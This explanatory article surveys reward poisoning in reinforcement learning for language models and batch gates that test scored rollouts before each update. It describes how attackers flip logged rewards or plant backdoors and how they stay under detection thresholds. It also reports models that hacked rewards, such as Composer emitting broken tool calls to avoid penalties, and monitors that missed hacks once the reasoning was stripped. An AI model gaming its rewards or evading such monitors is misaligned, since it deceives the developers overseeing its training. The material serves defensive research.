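# Batch gating against poisoned rewards in reinforcement learning

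## How rewards drive policy updates and how they get poisoned

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to improve reasoning and coding after a first phase of training on text. How well it works depends on the quality of the rewards, and someone who can tamper with them can steer what the model learns. Researchers call this tampering reward poisoning. Batch gating defends against it by testing the whole batch of scored outputs just before each adjustment and skipping the adjustment if the batch fails. How rewards change the model determines what the test must look for.

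### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. In the loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates answers to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser takes gradient steps based on the scores. Other pipelines score answers with a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against unit tests. Whatever assigns the reward is called a verifier.

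A rollout is one output together with its reward. The pipeline stores the reward, and the optimiser later reads this stored number, called the logged reward. The pipeline collects rollouts into a batch and uses the batch for one policy update, and the updated policy generates the next rollouts. After the verifier returns the reward, no later step in the basic loop checks the quality of the answer.

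The rule behind the update is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for the situation (such as a prompt), a for the output, and π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the model gives that output in that situation. J is the average reward the policy earns. ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make a more likely. The reward R sets how far to move, whether or not R is correct, and a negative R reverses the direction. E is an average over situations and outputs, which the trainer estimates from the batch.

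Cursor, which makes a code editor, has applied this rule to logged user behaviour. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the user accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), so the model learns to show a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. Cursor reported that the model handled over 400 million requests a day and that rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

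### From rewards to advantages

Raw rewards make a poor guide when some prompts are much easier than others, so most methods first subtract a baseline. The result is the advantage: how much better a rollout scored than some standard of comparison. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, takes that standard from the model's other answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, trace most open reasoning models to the combination of GRPO with automatically checked rewards. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

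Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant below the line to avoid division by zero.) A positive advantage makes the update encourage the answer, and a negative one makes the update discourage it.

Suppose the policy answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. If an attacker changes the logged reward of one wrong answer from 0 to 1, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

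| Answers | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| Wrong answer with the flipped reward | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update now encourages the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones. It also encourages the correct answers about a quarter less than before, although their rewards did not change. These figures use the population standard deviation, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out in full. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions differ. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would give the flipped answer −0.54 before the flip and +1.21 after it, so the sign would still change.

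A flip does more damage on a prompt where the policy fails every time. With eight zeros, all advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. One false 1 gives a wrong answer an advantage of +2.65, about twice that in the example above. The advantage is this large because it is divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, enlarges advantages for questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal, but a single flip makes the rewards unequal, so the group is kept. Dr. GRPO, another variant, drops the division. The flip in the first example then moves the answer's advantage from −0.25 to +0.625, which is a smaller effect but still reverses the sign.

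### Who can write to the reward record

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks on reinforcement learners by five targets: rewards, the environment, observations, actions and the policy. In a language-model pipeline, several parties can influence the rewards.

The verifier is designed to write the rewards, so an intruder who controls the grading program, or who has planted a flaw in the model that acts as judge, controls every reward it returns. Tampering with the answer key is nearly as effective, because a sound program that compares answers with a false key logs false rewards. Gupta and Joshi identify four points at which errors enter the loop: the reference answers, the step that extracts and normalises the model's answer, the checker or judge, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker. They are mostly concerned with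 accidents, but an attacker could use the same points.

When a developer trains on users' behaviour, users can affect the recorded rewards. In the simplified Tab scheme, a user who accepts a bad suggestion logs +0.75 instead of the −0.25 an honest user would have logged. Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new versions as often as every five hours. Neither post mentions tampering. At 400 million requests a day, one dishonest account would barely change the average, so an attacker would presumably need many accounts, or a kind of code so rare that few honest users accept or reject suggestions for it.

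Distributed training adds machines that the developer does not own. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, learned from rollouts generated on volunteers' computers, and anyone could join. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, explain that these workers also ran the model's code on their own hardware and reported rewards and advantages along with the text. Validators could check cryptographically that a worker had run the right model. The paper also lists a check that the reported rewards and advantages fell within a predefined range. This check would stop a reward of 1,000, but it would miss a false 1 in place of a 0 because both values are within the range.

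### Poisoning, hacking and error

A logged reward can be wrong without any attacker. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier error random when it depends on nothing but whether the answer is in fact correct, and systematic when it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. They write ρ⁺ for the rate at which the verifier rewards wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it rejects right ones. Under random errors the useful part of the signal shrinks by the factor

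J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

This J is a different quantity from the average reward above. Theory predicts slower learning while J is positive, no learning at zero, and learning in the wrong direction below zero. Experiments broadly agree. In one that the survey reports, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted, compared with 75.85% when trained on clean rewards. Tolerance for inverted rewards varies by model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

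Systematic errors can be far worse, because the policy can learn to trigger them. This is reward hacking, in which the model, without any outside attacker, finds outputs that score well without doing the task. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, also in the survey, a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of loophole worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Cursor saw reward hacking in production with Composer. Its pipeline at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call, and the model learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. The first case is a warning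 for any defence that discards rollouts, because a policy can learn to trigger the discard rule.

Poisoning differs from both because an attacker chooses the errors, and can scatter them to resemble random noise or concentrate them where they serve a purpose. If an attacker inverts every reward on 2% of the prompts, and the policy's success rate on those prompts is about average, J over the whole data set falls only to 0.96, a level of noise that would hardly affect training. On the chosen prompts, however, J is −1, so the update pushes the policy towards wrong answers. An average error rate is therefore weak evidence about whether somebody is steering the model.

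Poisoned rewards can also change the policy's behavior on prompts the attacker did not choose, because training updates parameters that the model uses for all prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that this sharing can suppress hacking as well as amplify it. The paper contrasts this with the view that training only filters what the base model could already produce, in which case any hacks would be inherited from that model. It studies accidental false positives, but the mechanism is the same when an attacker writes the false reward. Experiments on hacking and verifier error are therefore good evidence of how updates respond to false rewards. They are weaker evidence on detection, because the errors in them were not planned around a particular test.

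### What the attacker can change, how much, and to what end

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) first formalized how an attacker can force a chosen policy on a reinforcement learner by changing rewards. Earlier attacks targeted multi-armed bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner repeatedly picks from a few options and its choice does not affect the situation it faces next.

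Their victim learns from a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. From these it estimates how the world behaves and what pays, and then computes the best policy for the estimated world. The attacker has read all the records and knows the learner's algorithm. He may rewrite any reward but nothing else. He wants the learner to adopt a target policy π†, and he wants to get there with the smallest possible total change to the rewards:

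minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to π† being the learner's only optimal policy under r

where r⁰ stands for the original rewards and r for the altered ones.

Ma and colleagues prove that the attacker can always succeed, whatever the target policy, if the world has finitely many states and actions and each state-action pair occurs at least once in the records. The attacker starts with a table of long-run values in which the target action is worth a small amount ε in every state and every other action is worth 0. Solving the Bellman equation, which links long-run values to immediate rewards, gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for every other action, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts the future. When the attacker enters these rewards in the log, the target policy becomes the best one.

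Their smallest example has two states, in each of which staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. Swapping these rewards in four records makes the learner always move. Other attacks needed much smaller changes relative to the rewards. In a simulated vehicle with 400 records, the total change was 0.73 against an overall reward magnitude of 112.94 (both measured as the square root of the sum of squares), and the vehicle drove close to the attacker's destination instead of its own. The paper proves two bounds on the size of the change an attack needs, and both grow in proportion to how much worse the target policy looks on the clean data, plus a safety margin. A small change is therefore enough to plant a policy only slightly worse than the honest optimum. An attacker who minimises the sum of absolute changes can also change only a small fraction of the records, which the paper notes may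 be harder to detect.

The guarantee does not extend to language models. Ma's learner solves for the optimum on a fixed dataset, whereas a language model is trained in many small steps, each on new rollouts that the attacker cannot see in advance. A policy gradient also reinforces only outputs that occur in the batch. In the "python" experiments, the damage tracked the size of the advantage the trigger earned multiplied by how often the policy produced the trigger at the start. An attacker who can edit only rewards is limited to the behaviour that appears in the batch. Supplying the outputs gives an attacker more freedom, as *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed for decentralised GRPO, where malicious nodes shared doctored answers and every node computed the rewards for itself.

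In language model training, an attacker can usually alter only a share of the data, and often aims to plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models such an attacker. He swaps the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in a small percentage of the human comparisons used to train a reward model, always on prompts with the trigger phrase, and the resulting distortion carries over into the logged rewards. He also wants the model to behave normally on ordinary prompts. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't have this constraint and is likely to leave more widespread traces in a batch.

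In the basic case for a batch gate, which lies between these settings, the attacker can overwrite the logged rewards of some share of the rollouts but cannot change the outputs, the training code or the gate.

### The dispute over rule-based rewards

Researchers disagree about whether such an attacker can poison training when the reward comes from a fixed rule. Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". A rule scores the answers, so there are no outside preference labels for the attacker to flip. Their threat model also excludes attacks by untrusted nodes, since it assumes central training with a trusted compute provider.

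Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, argue that rule-based verifiers make training more vulnerable. They left the verifier untouched and added about 200 poisoned prompts, some 2% of the training data, which implanted a backdoor that disabled a model's safety behaviour.

The two results are compatible. Sanderson's claim is about preference labels and holds for them, but it does not cover answer keys, test suites or workers who report their own scores, any of which can cause a rule-based pipeline to log a false reward. The claim also applies less widely as developers extend the method to medicine and open-ended writing, where, as Gupta and Joshi observe, verification relies on rubrics and model judges. Guo's attack poses a different problem for gating. The verifier applied its rule correctly throughout, so every logged reward was accurate by the pipeline's own standard, and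 a gate that searches a batch for false rewards would have found none.

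## Where the gate sits and what it does with a flagged batch

A batch gate runs after the verifier has logged the rewards and before the optimiser makes a permanent change to the model. It compares each new batch with a clean reference, meaning trusted data (or statistics computed from such data) that show what normal rewards look like. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the batch: the outputs, their logged rewards and any other evidence the test uses.
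2. Compute a score s that rises as the batch departs from the clean reference.
3. Compare s with a threshold T, which the developer has fixed in advance.
4. If s is at most T, apply the policy update and refresh the clean reference with the accepted batch.
5. If s is above T, skip the update and leave the model, the optimiser and the clean reference unchanged.
6. In either case, log the score and the decision, then go on to the next batch.

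A gate that runs later can use more evidence. Before the gradient is computed, it can test only the outputs and rewards, but skipping a batch then avoids computing the gradient. Afterwards, it can test the gradient too. A gate can also let the optimiser take a trial step, measure the changed model on separate data, and undo the step if the result is bad.

Or (2026), in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, built a gate that uses such trial steps. It measures the average loss (prediction error) on 16 fixed held-out examples and computes

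v = y(θ′) − ŷ

where θ′ stands for the weights after the trial step, y for the loss on the 16 examples and ŷ for a moving average of the losses after earlier accepted steps. If v is at most a tolerance ε, the gate keeps the step and updates ŷ to (1 − α)ŷ + αy(θ′), where α sets how quickly old measurements fade. Otherwise it restores the last accepted state and leaves ŷ alone. The tests used an image classifier and a small text model, with instability created on purpose by multiplying the gradients by 300 for ten steps. This preprint, which has not been through peer review, covers supervised learning, where there are no rewards to poison. It is useful here for its order of operations and gives no evidence that such a gate would detect tampering.

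The preprint also argues against testing the loss on the training batch, because the same data produced the update. Poisoned rewards make this problem worse because false 1s raise a batch's average reward, making the batch look like progress.

### What a skip has to freeze

Skipping a flagged batch must leave both the weights and the optimiser state unchanged. Setting the gradient to zero changes both under Adam, a common optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, which drives the update, and a running estimate of their size, by which it divides the update. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, a step with a zero gradient still moves the weights about 90% as far as the step before, because the average still contains earlier gradients. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) met a related problem in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, where they kept the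 gradients of flagged rollouts away from part of a model. Adam's division would have cancelled the intended change in the size of the updates, so they compute the size estimate from the gradients before masking.

A gate that uses trial steps must restore the optimiser state along with the weights when it rejects a batch, as Or's gate does. Otherwise, the rejected gradient would stay in the optimiser's running averages and affect later updates.

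Rejected batches must also stay out of the clean reference. Otherwise an attacker could send many obviously poisoned batches and shift the reference until such batches looked normal, even if the gate rejected every one. The reference can still drift slowly when it is refreshed only from accepted batches. Under Or's rule, a step with v just below ε raises ŷ by almost αε, so an attacker who stays under the threshold can move the reference a little with every batch.

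When the gate skips a batch, the position in the data still has to advance, or the pipeline may load the same poisoned records again. The model does not change during a skip, so clean rewards on similar prompts should look as they did before, and the frozen reference remains valid. But if the prompts change, for instance because the next part of the data set is harder, the gate may reject every batch. Since neither the model nor the reference changes, the rejections can then continue indefinitely. A simple safeguard is to limit the number of consecutive skips and have a person investigate when the limit is reached.

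### Possible responses to a flag

Skipping the batch requires the least information of the available responses, but it also throws away the clean rollouts in the batch.

| Response | What it requires | When it acts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the batch | Evidence that the batch contains bad rewards, without knowing which | Before the update | All clean rollouts in the batch |
| Drop single rollouts | A flag on each bad rollout | Before the advantage calculation | The flagged rollouts; any missed ones remain |
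| Set a penalty reward | A flag on each bad rollout, and evidence that the output itself is bad | Before the advantage calculation | Harm to good outputs after a false alarm |
| Hold the batch for review | A slower test or a person, and storage | Before the update, after a delay | Time, during which the rollouts go out of date |
| Roll back to a checkpoint | A saved model from before the poisoning | After one or more updates | Every good update since the checkpoint |

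Responses that act on single rollouts change the advantages of the rest of the group. Take the earlier example of eight answers, in which an attacker flips the reward of one wrong answer to 1. If the test flags exactly that answer, the GRPO formula gives these advantages:

| Response | Two correct answers | Answer with the flipped reward | Five other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
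| Drop the answer | +1.58 | none | −0.63 |
| Give it the mean reward of the others | +1.69 | 0 | −0.68 |
| Set its reward to −1 | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 |
| Advantages without the attack | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The mean-reward rule comes from *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned video simulator. Errors in the simulator can make a failed action look successful. Giving a flagged rollout the mean reward of the others removes it from the update while keeping the group at eight, which suits software built for groups of fixed size. The remaining advantages are about 7% larger than if the trainer had dropped the rollout.

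A penalty pushes the policy away from the flagged output, so it is risky unless the output is bad. Suppose the attacker instead changes the reward of one of the two correct answers from 1 to 0. That answer's advantage falls to −0.38. A test may rightly flag the reward as false, but if the pipeline then sets it to −1, the advantage becomes −2.00 and the defence does more damage than the attack. Dropping the rollout would only have lost one correct example. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares dropping flagged rollouts, called screening in the paper, with a fixed penalty and with one that grows with the monitor's score. In the paper's experiments, stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also taught the model more evasion.

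Ward and colleagues use the flag to choose which parameters to update. They add two sets of neurons to the model. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, flagged rollouts update only one, and the developer deletes that one after training. The method doesn't change the logged rewards. They built it for reward hacking, where flagged outputs tend to share a behaviour that the removable neurons can absorb. False rewards that an attacker scatters may have no behaviour in common, so the method might work less well against them.

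Holding data makes sense when a slower check can determine whether the data is valid. *OSCC* (2026), a method for learning with hidden information, has detailed rules for this. If a record's observations do not match when the system replays them, the system keeps the record with a reason code and excludes it from the update. If a counter has a gap, the system replays the record from its source. It quarantines any record in which information meant only for later scoring reached the policy's input. Reason codes matter for a batch gate too, because a developer looking for the attacker needs to see the rejected rewards and why the gate rejected them.

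Rolling back relies on testing the model instead of the batch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, sets conditions for promoting a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The model must improve on at least 500 held-out samples by more than the variation between random seeds, not have drifted too far, and produce well-formed outputs. Low entropy, meaning little variety in the outputs, blocks promotion only if the variance of the rewards has also collapsed and the held-out score has stopped moving. These conditions measure what the model has learned, which a test on one batch of rewards can't do. They would still miss a backdoor, since ordinary held-out prompts don't contain its trigger.

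### From flagged rollouts to a flagged batch

Many tests flag single rollouts, but the gate acts on the whole batch. The right way to turn rollout flags into a batch decision depends on the test's catch rate (the share of bad rollouts it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of clean rollouts it flags).

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured both for reward hacking. They told three frontier models to look for ways to pass the tests of command-line tasks without doing the tasks as intended. This gave 3,632 hacked trajectories, each a full record of an agent's work, which the researchers compared with 2,352 legitimate solutions produced without that instruction. The language model GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each trajectory was. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, it caught 82% of the hacks. That fell to 62% when the researchers rewrote the agents'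 reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and to 44% when they left only the actions and their results.

The 44% may be optimistic. The researchers appear to have shortened only the hacked trajectories, since the clean ones have the same average score in all three comparisons. A monitor that reads only actions would have to judge the clean trajectories from actions too, so its false-alarm rate could differ from 5%.

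Suppose a batch contains 128 rollouts and the monitor flags each clean one with 5% probability. A rule that skips the batch on any flag would skip 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%, of clean batches, and training would nearly stop. The gate therefore has to count flags. In a clean batch the count averages 128 × 0.05 = 6.4, with a standard deviation of √(128 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 2.47. Three standard deviations above the mean is 13.8, so the gate could skip batches with 14 or more flags. About one clean batch in 200 would reach this threshold.

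If 13 of the 128 rollouts are hacks, the result depends heavily on what the monitor can read:

| Monitor's input | Catch rate per rollout | Expected flags in the batch | Chance of at least 14 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 82% | 16.5 | 87% |
| Reasoning without mentions of hacking | 62% | 13.8 | 53% |
| Actions and results only | 44% | 11.5 | 24% |

The same arithmetic gives the number of bad rollouts at which the expected count reaches the threshold:

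m = (T − nf) / (c − f)

Here n is the batch size, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. With T = 14, m is about 10 rollouts at the 82% rate and about 20 at the 44% rate. In a larger batch, a smaller share of hacks is enough to raise the expected count to the threshold, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. For a batch of 8,192 rollouts, the same three-standard-deviation rule gives a threshold of 469 flags, and at the 82% rate the expected count reaches it with about 77 hacks, less than 1% of the batch.

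All these figures assume that a flag on one rollout doesn't change the chance of a flag on another. This assumption is weaker for GRPO batches, which contain several answers to each prompt, because a prompt that makes one clean answer look suspicious will probably do the same to others. Catch rates also depend on the task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that monitors caught some models' hacks more often than others', mostly because the models hacked on different tasks. Wong and colleagues found that hacks with more code comments were somewhat more likely to get past their judge, so a change in how the model writes could change the flag rate across a whole batch.

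Even modest correlation between flags raises the threshold. For example, with 16 prompts, eight answers each, and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between flags within a group, the standard deviation rises from 2.47 to 3.82, and the threshold at three standard deviations rises from 14 flags to 18. At the 82% rate, a batch with 13 hacks would then usually go unnoticed. Setting the threshold from the monitor's flag counts on many complete clean batches is safer, because those counts reflect whatever correlation exists.

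A gate can also count flags within each group, as Wang and colleagues do for their robot policies. They replay the actions of each apparently successful rollout in the simulator with different random noise, and flag the rollout if the replay looks like a failure. If they flag more than two of the eight rollouts in a group, they discard the group. At a 5% false-alarm rate with independent flags, this rule would discard about 0.6% of clean groups. It works well against concentrated attacks. If an attacker falsifies four rewards on one prompt and the test has the 82% catch rate, the group reaches three flags 88% of the time, whereas the batch of 128 would reach 14 flags less than 10% of the time. But Wang's check covers only rollouts with a positive reward, so it would not detect an attacker who marks successes as failures.

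### A published sequence of gates

In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) describe the complete set of gates from a production run. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on rollouts from independent computers on Reliquary, an open network whose coordinator pays operators for verified work. Unlike the volunteers in INTELLECT-2, these operators send only text, and the coordinator grades it.

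The coordinator also fixes the random numbers that operators must use to choose each token (a word or part of a word). The trainer can then work out which token its own model would have chosen with the same numbers. The share of tokens that agree, counted where the choice was uncertain, is the match rate, and it indicates how closely the operator's model resembles the trainer's. In slightly condensed form, the gates run in this order:

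| Test | Response to a failure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has a valid assignment, and the model version is at most 16 checkpoints old | Refuse the rollouts | Freshness |
| The coordinator grades the outputs and checks their integrity | Reject them without pay | Reward integrity |
| The 16 rewards in a group have a standard deviation of at least 0.24 | Do not train on the group; audit a sample of such groups | Learning signal |
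| Each rollout has a match rate of at least 90%, and no token falls too far below the trainer's choice | Remove the rollout from the loss | Origin of the text |
| The group as a whole has a match rate of at least 90%, and no rollout is below 50% | Cancel the group | Origin of the text |
| The gradient norm is finite and at most 100 | Skip the step | Numerical health |
| Rollouts with suspicious tokens get the same reward when graded again | Withhold payment | Reward integrity, after the update |

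The trainer computes the match rates during the training pass, so by the time a group fails, its rollouts may already have contributed to the gradient. To cancel the group, the trainer processes it again with the sign of every advantage reversed, and the two contributions sum to zero before the optimiser updates the weights. This works because the pipeline takes only one step per batch. Pipelines that take several steps usually clip the update, and clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so a reversed pass would not cancel the original exactly.

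Over the 131 steps with full records, the tests on single rollouts removed 1.46% of the rollouts that reached them, and group rejection removed at most another 1.0%. Removing rollouts this way can itself bias the updates. Early in the run, these gates rejected eight groups from an operator with match rates as low as 0.58. The operator was either faulty or forging its text, and a match rate cannot distinguish the two. A match rate also does not test the reward, since text from the right model can still have a false grade.

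A limit on the gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient, protects against numerical failure. In 158 steps the norm never exceeded 0.083, about 1,200 times below the limit, and the trainer skipped no steps. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used a stricter limit in a pretraining run, where a model learns from text without rewards. The trainer skipped five steps when the norm exceeded 5, which happened twice. Neither limit is likely to stop reward poisoning, because a false reward of 1 in place of a 0 produces an advantage of ordinary size and mainly changes the direction of the update.

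Reward integrity therefore depends mainly on the coordinator's grading, which prevents operators from writing their own rewards but doesn't protect against a false answer key or a compromised grader. The test on the spread of rewards would not help in those cases. As with DAPO's filter, a single false 1 among 16 rewards gets a group of failures into training, because it raises the standard deviation to 0.242.

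A second grading, with the trainer's own tokens in the suspicious places, also checks the rewards, but it runs only after the optimiser step. In 70 groups, the second grading changed the reward after the model had already learned from the first. Fanucci and El Hassani call this check "an economic defense, not a training defense". The trainer could instead hold suspicious groups until the second grading is complete. It accepts rollouts up to 16 checkpoints old, and a step took a median of 68 minutes, so it could hold a fresh group for up to about 18 hours.

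## Tests that use only the logged rewards and gradients

The simplest score for a batch gate is the average of the logged rewards. Suppose a batch holds 1,024 rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1, and the clean reference shows that the policy succeeds half the time. Each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the rewards are independent, their average has a standard error (its typical distance from the true success rate) of 0.5/√1,024, or 0.0156. An attacker who changes 1% of all the rewards (about ten) from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.01, which is 0.64 standard errors. Changing 5% raises it by 3.2 standard errors.

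A gate that skips any batch whose average reward is more than three standard errors above the expected average would reject about one clean batch in 740. It would catch 58% of batches in which 5% of the rewards are false, but under 1% of batches in which 1% are false.

Real batches are noisier than this, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 15% of the time and the other half 85% of the time, and each batch contains eight answers to each of 128 randomly drawn prompts. The average then also depends on which prompts are in the batch, and the standard error doubles to 0.033. The 5% attack moves the average by only 1.5 standard errors. Comparing each prompt with its own earlier success rate removes this source of noise and raises the shift to 4.5 standard errors, but it requires the developer to know the current success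 rate on every prompt, and these rates change as the policy learns.

### Adding up evidence over several batches

The gate can detect a small shift by pooling batches, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rewards. In the example with independent rewards, the shift from a 1% attack reaches three standard errors after (3/0.64)², or about 22 batches. By then the model has trained on roughly 225 false rewards.

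A cumulative-sum test pools the evidence continuously, so nobody has to guess when the attack began. After each batch the gate computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

where z_t is the number of standard errors by which batch t exceeds the expected average, and k is an allowance for noise. The gate raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. On clean data z averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling S back to zero. Under the 1% attack z averages 0.64. With k set to half of that, S climbs by 0.32 per batch on average. The table compares this test, with h = 8, to the test on single batches. The figures for the cumulative test come from a standard approximation for normally distributed scores.

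| Test | Clean batches per false alarm | Average batches to an alarm, 1% attack | Average batches to an alarm, 5% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single batch, three standard errors | 740 | 110 | 1.7 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.32, h = 8 | 1,700 | 24 | 3 |

The cumulative test finds the weak attack much sooner, but by then the model has already learned from more than twenty poisoned batches, so skipping the current one doesn't help much. Rolling back to a checkpoint makes more sense. The last batch at which S was zero gives an estimate of when the attack began, and therefore which checkpoint to use.

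A more serious problem is that successful training also raises the average reward. If the policy improves by 0.1 percentage points per batch and the expected average stays fixed, the cumulative test raises an alarm after about 20 batches with no attacker present. Updating the expected average from recent batches prevents these alarms, but it also hides a slow attack, because a false reward of 1 raises the average as much as an earned one. In a reward-hacking experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

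### Testing whether rewards come from one distribution

In a bandit problem, each of the N options, called arms, gives rewards drawn from its own fixed distribution, so rewards from one arm should look alike early and late in the run. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses this property to detect reward poisoning, with a method based on a statistical test of homogeneity.

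After every round the learner computes the average reward of each arm so far and puts an interval around it. For an arm with n rewards the interval extends on both sides by

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn² / 3δ) )

where σ bounds the noise in the rewards and δ is the false-alarm probability the learner will accept. The interval narrows as rewards accumulate. If nobody has tampered with the arm, its true mean should lie inside all of its intervals, from the first round to the latest. The learner reports an attack when the intervals of some arm have no point in common.

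The paper proves that the probability of any false alarm in the whole run is at most δ. This is stronger than a limit on each test. A gate with a 1% false-alarm rate per batch would almost certainly reject some clean batches in a run of a thousand.

In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually detected older attacks, which lower the rewards of every arm except the attacker's preferred one, before they had steered the learner for long. Attacks designed around the test can still succeed. For UCB1 and ε-greedy, two common bandit algorithms, their success depends on the first reward from the first arm, which neither the attacker nor the learner controls. If this reward exceeds the true mean of the attacker's preferred arm by more than β(1), an attack that escapes detection will very probably fail or require changes that grow in proportion to the length of the run. If it falls short of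 that margin, an attack can succeed with high probability while triggering the alarm with probability at most δ. Against some other learning algorithms, such attacks can succeed almost always.

Wang and colleagues leave open what the learner should do after an alarm, so their results cover detection but not containment. Later work has not resolved this question. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) omits detection from its threat model and lists anomaly detection as future work.

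The test carries over poorly to language models. One could treat each prompt as an arm, but the policy's success rate on a prompt is supposed to change during training, so honest rewards would eventually fail the test. The intervals are also wide. With 1,000 prompts, binary rewards and δ = 0.05, the interval after eight answers to a prompt is ±0.98, which covers every possible average. After 64 answers it is still ±0.39.

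However, a fixed rule should give the same final answer to a prompt the same grade throughout training. If the log shows a reward of 1 for "42" in one rollout and 0 for "42" in another, on the same prompt, one of the rewards is wrong (or the format of one answer confused the checker). This comparison takes little compute and does not depend on how good the policy is. It would not detect a false answer key, which produces the same wrong grade each time.

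### Outliers that mask each other

Another approach is to look for rollouts whose scores lie far from the rest of the batch, say more than k standard deviations above the mean. This is no use for binary rewards, because when half the rewards are 1, every reward lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, whether it is true or false. It makes more sense for graded rewards, such as a judge's marks out of ten, or for other measurements of each rollout.

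Even there, outliers can mask each other, because they raise the mean and the standard deviation that the test compares them with. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *BE-CTDE*, derive the exact limit for a system that looks for misbehaving agents in a group, and the algebra is the same for rollouts. Suppose F values out of n equal d and the others equal 0. The mean is Fd/n, and the standard deviation is d√(F(n − F))/n. Each outlier lies (n − F)d/n above the mean, so the test flags it only if

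(n − F)d/n > k · d√(F(n − F))/n, which simplifies to F < n/(1 + k²)

The size d cancels, so more extreme outliers are no easier to catch. With k = 3, the test works only if the outliers make up less than 10% of the batch. In a batch of 1,024, it can flag 102 equal outliers, but it flags none if there are 103. Huang and colleagues use k = 1.5, which allows at most two flags in a group of eight agents. If three of the eight are adversaries, the test misses at least one.

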